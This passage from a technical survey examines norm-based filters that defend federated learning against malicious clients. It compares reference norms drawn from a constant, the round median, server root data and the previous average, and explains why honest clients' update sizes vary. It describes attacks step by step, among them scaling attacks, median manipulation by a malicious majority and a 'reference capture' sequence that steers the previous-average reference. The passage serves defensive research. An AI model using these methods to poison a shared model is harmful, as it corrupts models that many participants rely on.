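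Two of the ten sites were malicious and aimed to make the model bad at everything. Each trained normally, then reversed its update u and multiplied it by four, so it sent −4u instead of u. If all ten sites had the same update, the eight honest ones would contribute 8u and the two attackers −8u, and the average would be zero. The real updates differed, so this calculation is only an illustration.

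The table gives the average macro-F1 over the ten runs.

| Rule | No attack | Two sites send −4u |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.706 | 0.091 |
| Norm test alone, κ = 3.5 | 0.706 | 0.691 |
| Norm test and direction test | 0.708 | 0.696 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.690 | 0.650 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 0.686 |

The norm test alone recovered nearly all the lost performance. Its lead over multi-Krum is within the margin of error, but it does not compare updates with one another, and it did not reduce performance when there was no attack. Some of the remaining gap of 0.015 may come from missing data rather than from the attack getting through. Xu and colleagues point out that, in their own tests, even a perfect filter loses the data that the malicious clients would have contributed if they had been honest.

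The choice of κ = 3.5 explains why the filter worked so well. In early rounds without an attack, the median honest update was 1.22 times as long as the reference update. A reversed update four times that length would be 4.9 times as long as the reference, well above the threshold. After the fourfold scaling, a reversed update could pass only if the site's normal update was less than 0.875 times as long as the reference.

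If the two sites had shortened their updates to just under the threshold, they could have moved the model by up to 2 × 3.5/10 = 0.7 times the reference length in each round. Eight honest updates of median length would together move it by at most about 0.98 times that length, and only if they all pointed the same way. The good result therefore depends on the attackers sending updates longer than the threshold.

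The norm test also made little difference when malicious sites poisoned only their labels. When they changed each label to the next class, plain averaging scored 0.673 and the norm test 0.677. When they labelled all attack traffic as normal, both scored 0.689. These attacks did little damage even without the norm test, and they involved no scaling that it could detect.

The study is small, with a model of only 2,319 parameters and one dataset with simulated sites. Every site trains for the same number of steps, which removes one reason for honest updates to differ in length. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, writers with more images took more steps. Aljumaily and colleagues chose κ using one of the ten runs they later used for evaluation, and they acknowledge that this may make the results look better than they should.

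The attack is also among the easier ones to stop with a norm limit. *RoFL* found that a norm bound prevents strong attacks on overall accuracy more easily than it prevents backdoors. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that simple test conditions are a wider problem. About 40% of the papers used simplistic attacks, and around 30% relied only on MNIST, where models are hard to poison even without a defence.

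## Where the server's reference norm comes from

The norm test limits how far attackers can move the model in one round, and the limit is proportional to the threshold B. A server can fix B in advance or set it as a multiple of a reference norm. The reference norm can be the median norm of the round's updates, the norm of an update that the server computes on its own data, or the norm of the previous round's average. Attackers can influence a median or a previous average, but not a fixed number.

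### A fixed constant

The simplest rule accepts client i's update u_i if ‖u_i‖ ≤ B, with the same B in every round. Sun and colleagues used constant bounds in their experiment with handwritten digits. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) applies a constant bound of 1 to the combined update instead of to each client's update.

Using a constant reference norm requires knowing the norms of honest updates in every round in advance, which is hard because they change as the model improves. Sun and colleagues expected honest updates to become small near convergence. Aljumaily and colleagues note that the norm of their server's own update also shrinks, but do not report how quickly.

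Suppose there are 80 honest clients and 20 attackers, the threshold B is 3, and honest updates have length 2 early in training and 0.5 near the end. An attacker can then send an update 1.5 times as long as an honest one early on, and six times as long near the end. Together, the attackers can move the model by 0.6 in any round. If the honest clients all agree, they can move it by 1.6 early on but only 0.4 near the end. The same threshold that keeps the attackers from outweighing the honest clients early in training therefore fails to do so near the end.

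A constant that suits the late rounds is too small for the early ones. With B = 0.75, the server would reject every honest update in the first round and keep the old model. The clients would then start from the same model again and send updates of about the same length, so training would never begin.

The server also has to choose B again if clients take more local steps or use a higher learning rate, because these changes usually make their updates longer. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that a very low limit also restricts what honest clients contribute, and rely on additional training by the server to make up for it.

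### The median norm of the round

The server can avoid predicting norms by measuring them. Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, use this rule as one of two checks:

B = λ · median(‖u_1‖, ‖u_2‖, …, ‖u_n‖)

The server sets the threshold B to λ times the median norm of all the updates. SignGuard, the defence by Xu and colleagues, does the same with a multiplier of 3 and adds a lower limit. B therefore changes with the update norms during training. If honest norms fall from 2 to 0.5, a multiplier of 3 lowers B from 6 to 1.5.

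Xu and colleagues assume that the median always belongs to the honest clients. More precisely, while honest clients are a majority, at least one honest norm is at or above the median and at least one is at or below it, so attackers can move the median only within the range of honest norms. The table shows how far they can move it when there are 100 clients.

| Attackers | Median if they all send very long updates | Median if they all send very short updates |
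|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th percentile of honest norms | 50th percentile |
| 20 | 63rd percentile | 37th percentile |
| 40 | 83rd percentile | 17th percentile |
| 49 | 98th percentile | 2nd percentile |
| 51 | Any value they choose | Any value they choose |

Very short updates have little direct effect on the model, but they lower the threshold for everyone else. If 40 attackers sent near-zero updates, the median would be the norm of an unusually short honest update, and the honest clients with the longest updates would be the first to exceed the threshold. SignGuard's lower limit would remove the short updates from the average, but the server calculates the median before it removes them.

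Once attackers are a majority of the clients in a round, they set the threshold. If they all send updates of length 200, the median becomes 200 and they all pass. This can happen even when attackers are a minority of all clients because, as Mai and colleagues point out, a random sample can contain a malicious majority. If 30% of a large pool is malicious and the server picks 20 clients per round, attackers outnumber honest clients in about 1.7% of rounds. A run of 500 rounds would have eight or nine such rounds, and a scaling attack needs only one. At 40% malicious, the share rises to about 13%.

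#### When one honest group dominates

The median can also fail without any attacker. Suppose 70 clinics treat routine cases and send updates of length 1, while 30 hospitals treat unusual cases and send updates of length 4. The median is 1, so a multiplier of 3 gives a bound of B = 3, and the server rejects the updates from all 30 hospitals.

Choi and colleagues observed something similar when clients' data changed during training. They started with 100 clients holding handwritten digits from MNIST. Every 100 or 250 rounds, either 20 clients switched to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, or 20 new clients joined with SVHN data. All clients were honest, and the task was still to recognise digits. Updates from clients with photographs tended to exceed the median-based threshold, and the shared model adapted poorly.

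A larger λ would admit these clients, but it would also admit longer malicious updates. If λ stayed the same, the median would rise to the newcomers' level only when they made up about half of the group. If a different 20 clients switched each time, this would happen at the third switch.

SLVR adapted much better, but the median rule was not the reason, because Choi and colleagues turned off SLVR's norm check for this experiment. They relied on its other check, which measures how accurate each client's model is on other clients' data.

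The median rule they used for comparison also took the median from the previous round, so that clients would know the threshold before sending their updates. Attackers who were a majority in one round could therefore loosen the threshold for the next.

### An update the server computes itself

A server with its own clean data does not need to trust the clients' norms. It trains on this root dataset to obtain an update r, takes ‖r‖ as the reference norm and sets B = κ‖r‖. Cao and colleagues compute r the way an honest client computes its update. The server trains a copy of the current model w on random batches of root examples, with the same number of steps, batch size and learning rate as the clients, and then subtracts w from the trained copy.

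The server and the clients train in the same way, so a change in the learning rate affects both, and the ratio ‖u_i‖/‖r‖ should change less than the norms themselves. The threshold B also falls as training converges. With κ = 3.5, B is 5.6 when the reference norm is 1.6 and 1.4 when it is 0.4.

The rule also does not need an honest majority, because malicious clients cannot change the root dataset, however many there are. Cao and colleagues use r to weight and rescale client updates instead of rejecting them. On MNIST, their method kept the error close to its attack-free level when up to 90% of clients were malicious.

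Attackers can still affect r indirectly. If they damage the model, its error on the root examples rises, which probably makes the server's update longer and the threshold looser.

#### Choosing κ

Aljumaily and colleagues calibrated κ for their intrusion detector on the first six rounds of one run without attackers. In each round, they divided the norm of each of the ten sites' updates by the reference norm. The 60 ratios had a median of 1.22, a 99th percentile of 1.93 and a maximum of 2.07, so κ = 1 would have rejected at least half of these honest updates.

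They set κ to 3.5, about 1.7 times the largest ratio they saw. This leaves honest sites plenty of room, but it also lets an attacker send an update 2.9 times as long as the median honest one.

The large margin was necessary. At κ = 2.5, which is still above every ratio in the calibration, the system rejected 9.2% of honest updates, compared with 0.9% at κ = 3.5. Some honest ratios must therefore have exceeded 2.5 in later rounds or in other divisions of the data, which the calibration missed because it covered only six early rounds of one run.

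The calibration also needs rounds that are known to be free of attackers. The experimenters could guarantee this, but a server starting a real federation usually cannot. It could instead simulate honest clients by dividing its root dataset, but the simulated clients would be too similar unless that dataset covered the differences among real clients.

#### How much root data is enough

Cao and colleagues varied the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on unevenly divided MNIST data. With 100 examples, the error under attack was already similar to that of plain averaging without an attack, and scaling attacks almost never succeeded. Larger root datasets helped only slightly.

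The 100 examples in the root dataset only have to give the server a rough idea of what an honest update looks like. They cannot replace the clients. A model trained on the root dataset alone had an error of 21%, compared with 5% when the clients took part.

Their theoretical result also supports using a larger root dataset. They proved an upper bound on the distance between the trained model and the best possible one, and its main term halves when the root dataset is four times as large. The proof assumes that the root and client examples come from the same distribution, so it does not cover an unrepresentative root dataset.

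#### Root datasets biased to one class

Cao and colleagues tested such root datasets separately, drawing a growing share of the 100 root examples from a single class and the rest evenly from the other classes. With ten classes, a share of 10% is unbiased. The table gives the error without an attack and under an attack designed for their method, with 20% of clients malicious.

| Share of root examples from one class | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
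|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 5% | 5% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 80% |
| MNIST, attack | 6% | 7% | 8% | 13% | 90% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 11% | 11% | 12% | 15% | 16% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST, attack | 14% | 14% | 16% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18% | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, attack | 20% | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% | 90% |

Moderate bias did little harm, but beyond a share of 40%, protection against the attack failed before ordinary accuracy did. On Fashion-MNIST with a share of 60%, the error without an attack was only 15%, so an operator testing under normal conditions would not have noticed that the protection had failed.

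*XFED* (2026) repeats the test on another dataset, Purchase, and also finds that more bias lowered the model's accuracy when there was no attack and made it more vulnerable to attacks.

These results apply only partly to a norm filter, because Cao and colleagues' method also uses the direction of r. On MNIST, scaling attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time at every level of bias, but attacks that mainly change the direction of updates ruined the model. This suggests that bias harmed the direction of the reference more than its length, though they did not report ‖r‖.

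Bias in the root examples could make r shorter or longer. If the model already handles the over-represented class well, its error on the root examples is low, so r is short and the server rejects too many honest clients. If the model handles that class badly, r is long and the threshold is too loose.

The house-number experiment gives more direct evidence about length. Choi and colleagues also tested a threshold based on a fixed public dataset of handwritten digits. The public data had been adequate until the clients' data changed. Updates from clients with photographs were far above the threshold in length, and the server rejected all of them.

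#### Synthetic and mismatched root data

Mai and colleagues deliberately gave the server poor data. For a task with 45 classes of handwritten letters and digits, they generated 900 images from a cursive computer font. For CIFAR-10, they used 900 photographs from another collection, which had no frogs, one of the ten classes. Training on the server's data alone gave at most about 22% accuracy on either task.

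They tested two filters based on this data. One compares the direction of each update with that of the server's gradient. The other scores each update by how much it appears to help on the server's data, minus a penalty for length, and drops the lowest-scoring half. Neither filter compares an update's norm with a reference norm, but the results show how far a server can trust such data.

On the handwriting task, with 30% of clients malicious and very uneven data (α = 0.1), the server combined the updates with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Accuracy was 81.5% without a filter, 69.1% with the direction filter and 67.1% with the other filter. Mai and colleagues explain that the filters also remove honest updates, which the geometric median could have used.

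Accuracy improved when the server also trained the shared model on its own data in each round and gave that training a small weight. It rose to 82.3% with the direction filter and 83.5% with the second filter. When 60% of clients were malicious, the second filter reached up to 77.3%, compared with 4.8% with neither a filter nor server training.

When the server's data had too much weight, accuracy with the direction filter fell from 84.1% to 61.1% on a less uneven division of the same task (α = 0.3), even though every client was honest. Mai and colleagues found that the server's training had led the model into a state where the filter rejected the clients' updates, and learning stopped.

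#### Where root data can come from

The server can build its root dataset from examples it already has, data the institution owns, or samples collected with consent and checked by hand (*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, 2026). Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, which asked employees to type on its Gboard keyboard. *FL-OA* (2026) describes a design in which a third party holds the root data and audits the updates. The paper also notes that malicious updates are harder to detect when the root update deviates from honest ones.

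Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, argue that servers rarely have trusted data that closely match the clients' data. A sample from one partner hospital might be easy to get, but it would reflect that hospital's patients. Cao and colleagues note that their method may fail if someone poisons the root dataset, and Aljumaily and colleagues leave that threat out of their analysis.

### The previous round's average

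A server without root data could use the average update from the previous round as r and again set B = κ‖r‖. This needs no extra training, and the bound adjusts as the model trains. Xu and colleagues suggest using the same average in place of a "correct" gradient when a server compares directions. The rule assumes that the previous average was sound and that this round's updates should resemble it.

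An average can be much shorter than the updates in it. In the example with 100 clients, honest updates of length 2 at right angles had an average of length about 0.2. With that average as the reference, a typical update in the next round would be ten times as long as the reference, and κ = 3.5 would reject all the updates. With ten clients the ratio would be about 3.2, and if all updates pointed the same way it would be 1. The server therefore cannot simply reuse a multiplier calibrated for a root dataset.

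#### Reference capture

An attacker can also change the reference. Aljumaily and colleagues call this reference capture and tested it on a version of their system that used the previous average as the reference r. That version accepted an update only if its length satisfied ‖u_i‖ ≤ B and its direction was within 90° of r, meaning the cosine of the angle between them was at least 0.

1. The attackers know r, because every client can see how the model changed in the previous round.
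2. They send updates of length 0.95B that point as far towards a worse model as the test allows. They chose a cosine of 0.02, an angle of about 89° from r.
3. The server accepts the updates and averages them with the honest ones, which tilts the average towards the attackers.
4. The tilted average becomes the next reference. The attackers again point 89° away from it, now further from the honest updates, and some honest updates fail the direction test.
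5. With fewer honest updates in the average, the attackers have a larger share of it, and the next reference tilts further.

The table compares this version with one that used the root dataset and the same direction threshold. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over ten runs.

| Reference | No attackers | 20% attackers | 30% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous average: macro-F1 | 0.670 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
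| Previous average: honest updates rejected | 21% | 85% | 97% |
| Root dataset: macro-F1 | 0.701 | 0.677 | 0.640 |

The captured model scored lower than a detector that labelled all traffic as normal, which would score about 0.04. If all the attackers passed the test, the filter removed most of the honest sites, and attackers made up roughly 63% of the accepted updates when 20% of sites were attackers and 93% when 30% were.

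Even without an attack, this version rejected 21% of honest updates. The version with the root dataset rejected 16.5%, so the strict direction threshold caused many of these rejections.

This failure depended on the direction test. Aljumaily and colleagues did not test a filter that checks only norms and uses the previous average as its reference, but a rough calculation suggests that it would also be vulnerable. If attackers make up a share a of the accepted clients and send identical updates of length B, and the honest updates nearly cancel out, the average has length about a·B. The next threshold is κ·a·B, which grows from round to round if κ·a is greater than 1. For κ = 3.5, this requires a share above about 29%. Three attackers out of ten could raise the threshold by 5% per round, and faster once the filter began rejecting honest clients.

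Attackers could also shrink the reference. Suppose 80 honest updates of length 2 are at right angles to one another. Their sum has length 2 × √80, or about 18. If 20 attackers know or can estimate this sum, each can send an opposite update of length about 0.9, which makes the average zero. The next threshold is then zero, so the server rejects every nonzero update, and training stops unless the server has a fallback.

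### AFLGuard and the distance from the reference

A server can also use r to limit how far each update is from it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, designed such a rule for asynchronous federated learning, where the server changes the model as soon as any one client reports. A median is not available in this setting, because there is no group of updates to compare. The AFLGuard server computes r on its own trusted data and accepts an update if

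‖u_i − r‖ ≤ λ‖r‖

This also limits the norm. The triangle inequality states that the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. Since u_i = r + (u_i − r),

‖u_i‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + ‖u_i − r‖ ≤ (1 + λ)‖r‖

In the same way, r = u_i − (u_i − r), so ‖r‖ ≤ ‖u_i‖ + ‖u_i − r‖, and therefore

‖u_i‖ ≥ ‖r‖ − ‖u_i − r‖ ≥ (1 − λ)‖r‖

Every accepted update has a norm between (1 − λ)‖r‖ and (1 + λ)‖r‖. If ‖r‖ = 2 and λ = 0.5, the server accepts norms from 1 to 3. If λ is 1 or more, there is no lower limit, and the server accepts even an update with norm zero.

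An update must have a norm inside the band to pass, but it can still fail because the distance also depends on direction. The table gives the longest update that can pass, as a multiple of ‖r‖.

| λ | Same direction as r | At right angles to r | Opposite to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | None passes | None passes |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.12 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.29 | 1.5 |

With λ = 2.5, the distance rule has the same upper limit on update length as a norm filter with κ = 3.5. However, the norm filter would accept an update of length 3.5‖r‖ pointing directly against the reference, while the distance rule would accept at most 1.5‖r‖ in that direction.

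The distance rule also protects the model when most of the accepted clients are attackers. All accepted updates lie within a ball of radius λ‖r‖ around r, and so does any average of them. If λ is below 1, the average cannot have a negative inner product with r.

This protection can exclude honest clients with unusual data, whose updates may point in quite different directions from r. A λ below 1 rejects every update at right angles to r, however short. An update at right angles with the median ratio of 1.22 from the intrusion-detection runs would need a λ of at least 1.58 to be accepted. At that value, an attacker can also send an update that points against the reference and have it accepted.

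Choi and colleagues compared a rule of this form, which they call a norm ball, with two norm limits. They used 100 clients with uneven data (α = 0.5), 10% of them malicious, and set aside 10,000 examples as public data to compute r. Against simple attacks, such as reversed updates, all three rules reached 77% to 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy after 500 rounds when the attackers tailored their updates to each rule.

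| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm below λ × the previous round's median | 88.3% | 70.9% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Norm below ‖r‖ from public data | 45.4% | 58.3% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Distance from r below λ‖r‖ | 96.5% | 79.8% | 30.8% | 29.1% |
| SLVR: median norm limit and accuracy check | 97.4% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

The distance rule did better than both norm limits on every dataset, but all three rules failed on the two harder ones. The comparison between the norm limits is less clear, because the public-data limit had no multiplier, and without one it can exclude many honest updates. SLVR also uses a median norm limit, so its advantage on the harder tasks came from its accuracy check.

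Gao and colleagues avoid using trusted data by comparing clients with past behaviour. Their server measures how much each new update differs from the same client's previous update, then divides this by how much the model changed between the two. It rejects the update if the ratio is out of line with those it has recorded so far. A client whose updates are always long can pass this test if they change smoothly, but the server needs an earlier update from the same client, which a phone that takes part only once cannot provide.

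## Why honest clients send updates of different sizes

Whichever reference norm the server uses, the multiplier κ has to allow for the spread in the sizes of honest updates. That spread comes from ordinary differences between clients. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) lists uneven class mixes, domain shifts, device quality, sensor type and participation patterns. Such differences can change how far a client's ideal model is from the shared one, how much of that distance the client covers in local training, or both.

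### A quadratic model of local training

Suppose client i's loss is ½‖w − c_i‖², where c_i is the model that fits its data best. The gradient is w − c_i, so one training step of size η replaces w with w − η(w − c_i). (Here η is the client's step size, not the server learning rate in the boost factor.) If η is between 0 and 1, each step shrinks the remaining distance to c_i by the factor 1 − η. After E steps, (1 − η)^E of the distance is left, and the client has covered the rest:

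u_i = (1 − (1 − η)^E)·(c_i − w)

The first factor is the share of the distance to the client's ideal model that the update covers. With η = 0.1, it is 10% after one step, 41% after five and 99.5% after fifty. The second factor is the gap between the client's ideal model and the shared one. In this setup, the number and size of the steps affect only the length of an update, while the client's data can affect both its length and its direction.

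If all clients have equal weight and use the same E and η, plain averaging converges to the average of the c_i, which also minimises the total loss. At that point the updates sum to zero, but a single client's update is zero only if its c_i equals the average. The client whose c_i is farthest from the average sends the longest update. Honest updates therefore all shrink to zero only if all clients have the same best model.

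### Ten honest clients in one dimension

Suppose nine clients have c = 0 and one has c = 10, so the true average is 1. All ten use η = 0.1 and E = 5, and the server rejects any update whose norm is more than three times the median norm for that round.

The factor of 0.41 is the same for every client, so it cancels when the server compares norms. The tenth client's norm divided by the median is |10 − w|/|w|. At w = −10 the ratio is 20/10 = 2, and the server accepts the client. At w = −5 the ratio is 15/5 = 3, and it rises above 3 as w moves from there toward 0.

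| Round | Model w at the start | Norm of each of the nine | Norm of the tenth | Ratio | Tenth client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.00 | 4.10 | 8.19 | 2.0 | accepted |
| 2 | −5.50 | 2.25 | 6.35 | 2.8 | accepted |
| 3 | −2.84 | 1.16 | 5.26 | 4.5 | rejected |
| 4 | −1.67 | 0.69 | 4.78 | 7.0 | rejected |
| 5 | −0.99 | 0.40 | 4.50 | 11.1 | rejected |

The tenth client's update gets shorter in every round, but the server rejects it because the other nine clients' updates shrink faster. From round 3 on, only those nine clients affect the model, and it settles at w = 0 instead of w = 1. Each of the nine ends with a loss of 0 instead of 0.5, while the tenth client ends with a loss of 50 instead of 40.5.

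A looser filter does not reliably help. In the same run with a multiplier of 10, the filter drops the tenth client in round 5 instead of round 3, and the model still ends at 0, because the ratio grows without limit as the model approaches 0. With the same clients and filter but a starting point of w = 20, the ratio never exceeds 9 and the model settles at 1.

This toy model has one parameter, every client's loss has the same curvature, and nine clients agree exactly, so the median can fall to zero. In real training, noise from small batches keeps the majority's updates from vanishing.

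One part of the example carries over to other losses. Suppose the clients form two groups with total weights a_1 and a_2, and every member of a group sends the same update, v_1 or v_2. When training stalls, the average update is zero, so a_1·v_1 = −a_2·v_2. If the second group is smaller, its updates are longer by the factor a_1/a_2. Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019) derive this relation in *Clustered Federated Learning* for the gradients of any two groups that no single model can satisfy. With nine clients against one, the factor is 9, as in the example at w = 1. With equal client weights, a filter at three times the median would reject any such group that makes up less than a quarter of the clients.

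### A skewed mix of classes

A client that holds mostly one or two classes has a different c_i from the others, so class skew can change both the direction and the length of its update. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *SpectralKrum* that clients that see only some of the classes produce gradients that point in legitimately different directions.

The effect of skewed data on update length depends on the network and the task. In *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained two image networks, AlexNet and the more modern ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits from the EMNIST collection. Each EMNIST client had 500 images, with about 50 of each digit in the even split, and about 230 of each of two digits and 5 of each of the other eight in the skewed split. In round 16, update lengths were more spread out under the skewed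 split, for AlexNet than for ResNet-18, and on CIFAR-10 than on EMNIST. On EMNIST, unequal amounts of data cannot explain the difference between the splits, because all clients had the same number of images.

The same experiments give an indirect measure of the spread in update lengths. Zhang, Chen and colleagues shrank every update longer than half the average length down to that limit. This does little harm when updates are about equally long, because they all shrink by about the same factor, but when lengths vary it shortens the longest updates most. On EMNIST, the limit lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 0.19% with even data and 3.60% with skewed data, compared with 0.02% and 0.10% for ResNet-18. So with a suitable network, clients with very different class mixes can send updates of similar length.

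### Rare and hard examples

A client whose examples the shared model gets wrong has a higher loss and starts training with larger gradients. In a standard classifier, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the score of its correct class has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that class. This magnitude is 0.01 for an example with p = 0.99 and 0.9 for a rare case with p = 0.1, which is 90 times as large. A few such rare cases can increase the size of the update and determine its direction, because the well-learned examples contribute so little.

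*On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) shows how disruptive honest clients of this kind may be. In an experiment with no attackers, it trained a model with FedAvg on characters handwritten by 3,400 people, using learning rates tuned for ten clients per round, and then raised the number of clients per round. In some runs, training accuracy fell by at least half within a single round. This happened in none of the runs with ten clients per round and in 80% of the runs with 800.

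Each collapse came with a spike in the norm of the averaged update. The paper attributes the spikes to clients whose data the current model fits badly, which a larger cohort is more likely to include. This is plausible, but the published plots show only the norm of the average, not the norm of each client's update. Scaling down large updates with an adaptive limit removed the collapses at every cohort size, so limiting the norm can be useful even when every client is honest.

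### More data and more local steps

Clients usually train for a fixed number of epochs, or passes over their own data, so a client with more examples takes more steps. In *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) divided CIFAR-10 among 16 clients with α = 0.1. In two epochs, the client with the least data took 16 steps and the client with the most took 408. When rounds have a fixed duration instead, faster devices take more steps, and any device can slow down from one round to the next.

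In the quadratic model, if two clients start equally far from their ideal models, 408 steps of size 0.001 give an update 21 times as long as 16 steps do. With steps of size 0.01, the ratio is only 6.6, because the client taking 408 steps nearly reaches its ideal model.

Wang, Liu and colleagues use the same quadratic model to show that unequal steps also distort plain averaging. With small steps, the global model converges to an average of the c_i weighted by the number of steps. Suppose the tenth client in the example takes 20 steps per round while the others still take five. It then covers 88% of the distance to its ideal model in a round, against 41% for the others, and under plain averaging the global model settles near 1.9 instead of 1. With very small steps, it would settle near 40/13, or 3.1. Under the norm filter, the client's ratio at w = −10 is 4.3 instead of 2, so the server rejects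 this honest client from the first round and the global model goes to 0.

The FedNova method divides each update by the client's number of steps before averaging. With two epochs per round, this raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.3%. When clients trained for a random two to five epochs, and took up to 1,020 steps, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 73.2%. A norm filter could also compare update lengths per step, but the server would have to trust the number of steps that each client reports.

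#### What extra epochs do in real networks

The quadratic model overstates the effect of extra epochs because all its steps point in the same direction. *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (Xiao, Wang and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) reports how far each client had moved from the shared model after every epoch, when training a small image network on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and α = 0.1. The table gives the average increase in squared distance and the update length it implies.

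| Local epochs | Added to the squared distance | Length of the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.61 |

Training for four epochs instead of one takes four times as many steps but makes the update only about 24% longer. On handwriting data divided by writer, a second epoch increased the squared distance from 0.208 to 0.266, which makes the update 13% longer.

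The update's length grows slowly with extra epochs because later epochs move the model less and each epoch moves it nearly at right angles to the earlier movement. The squared lengths of the separate movements added up to almost exactly the squared length of the whole update. If the three later movements were exactly at right angles to the first, four epochs would turn the update by about 37° compared with one epoch, which is a more noticeable change than the growth in its length.

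The CIFAR-10 averages cover only cases in which a client trained for at least four epochs. Most of these cases are probably from early rounds, because clients trained for an average of 3.8 epochs in the first hundred rounds and 2.0 in the last hundred. The logs also track the same clients from epoch to epoch, so they do not show how the update lengths of small and large clients compare after one epoch each.

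#### Why more steps also turn the update

The direction of a client's update can change even without noise. In *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, Charles and Konečný (2021) use a more general quadratic model, in which each client's loss has higher curvature in some directions than in others. After E local gradient steps with learning rate η, the client has covered a share 1 − (1 − ηa)^E of the distance to its optimum along a direction with curvature a, so it moves faster in directions with higher curvature.

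For example, a client's loss might have curvature 1 in one parameter and 0.1 in another, and its ideal model might be 1 away in both. With a step size of 0.1, one step moves the client by (0.1, 0.01), almost entirely along the steep direction. Fifty steps move it by about (0.995, 0.395), which is nearly 11 times as far and about 16° closer to the direction of the ideal model. Clients with different curvatures or numbers of steps therefore send updates that differ in direction as well as length.

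### Different learning rates and training methods

A client with a higher learning rate usually sends a longer update. In the first quadratic model, ten steps of size 0.01 cover 9.6% of the distance and ten steps of size 0.05 cover 40%, so the second update is 4.2 times as long even though the data and direction are the same. If the loss has different curvature in different directions, the learning rate also changes the update's direction, as extra steps do.

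Momentum, which adds a running total of earlier gradients to each step, widens these gaps. Under the formula that Wang, Liu and colleagues derive, with a momentum factor of 0.9 and a constant gradient, ten steps move the model as far as about 41 plain steps, and a hundred steps move it as far as about 910. A client that takes a hundred steps would therefore send an update about 22 times as long as a client that takes ten. The FedProx method narrows the gaps by penalising distance from the shared model. With a step size of 0.1, a penalty strength of 0.1 and a constant gradient, no number of steps can move the model farther than 100 plain steps would.

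Clients can avoid differences in update size caused by training settings if they all use the settings the server prescribes. But the server cannot observe their training, so a norm filter cannot distinguish an honest client with a misconfigured learning rate from one with unusual data.

### The stage of training

As training removes the part of the distance that all clients share, only the differences between clients remain. The overall size of the norms therefore changes during training, and the ratio between the longest update and the median can also grow, as it did for the tenth client.

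Sattler and colleagues ran two versions of an experiment with two clients and the MNIST digits over 1,000 rounds. In the first, one client held the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9. One network can learn all ten digits, and both the average update and the longer of the two client updates shrank towards zero. In the second, both clients held a random sample of all digits, but some labels were swapped, as if every 1 were labelled 7 and every 7 labelled 1 on one client. The average update again went to zero, but the longer client update stopped shrinking and even grew.

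Class skew alone does not force honest updates to stay large, but contradictory data does. A hospital with rare diseases may have only class skew, while one that labels the same scans differently from other hospitals has contradictory data. Sattler and colleagues note that a network too small to fit everyone's data also creates a lasting conflict. The experiment had no filter, and a filter could keep updates large even when the only difference is class skew. If the server had rejected the client with the digits 5 to 9, the model would never have learned those digits, and the client's updates would probably have stayed large.

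When clients' data really do conflict, a single shared model may be the wrong goal. In a CIFAR-10 test, Sattler and colleagues split 20 clients into four groups and shuffled the labels differently for each group. One shared model reached only about 20% accuracy, while separate models for each group reached nearly 60%.

### Honest norms in skewed federations

These causes usually occur together in practice. In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) recorded the mean and standard deviation of each client's update norms over a training run. The run had 100 clients, with ten chosen per round, and CIFAR-10 was divided among them with α = 0.3. One malicious client planted a backdoor. Its updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients, and its dataset was ordinary in size and class mix. Some honest clients had datasets that were both large and very uneven in class mix. Honest clients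 with longer and more variable updates were more likely to be mistaken for attackers.

The data do not show whether size or skew was responsible. Li and colleagues measured skew by the standard deviation of a client's class counts, which doubles when a client has twice as many images in the same proportions. A large client therefore looks more skewed than a small one with the same mix. Neither study shows how quickly the spread grows as α falls, because Li and colleagues recorded norms at only one value of α, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared an even split with a single skewed one.

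In the test by Aljumaily and colleagues, a tight norm bound affected sites with unusual class mixes the most. Every site took the same number of training steps, so differences in step count cannot have been the reason.

In other settings, clients differ mainly in direction. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* measured the angles between updates for next-word prediction on posts from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, with each author as one client. With 50 clients per round, the updates were on average almost at right angles to each other. The length of their average also fell with the square root of the number of clients, as it does for updates of equal length at right angles, so having 16 times as many clients cut it to about a quarter.

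Small random samples from the same population can also produce updates at right angles to each other in a model with many parameters, so right angles don't prove that a client's data is unusual. Local training also contributes. When clients sent only a single gradient computed on all their data, the length of the average fell only slightly as more clients joined, which suggests those gradients had more in common than the updates from local training.

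A norm filter ignores the direction of an update, so an honest client risks exclusion only if its data, number of steps or settings make its update long compared with the reference.

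## Which honest clients a norm filter rejects, and the cost

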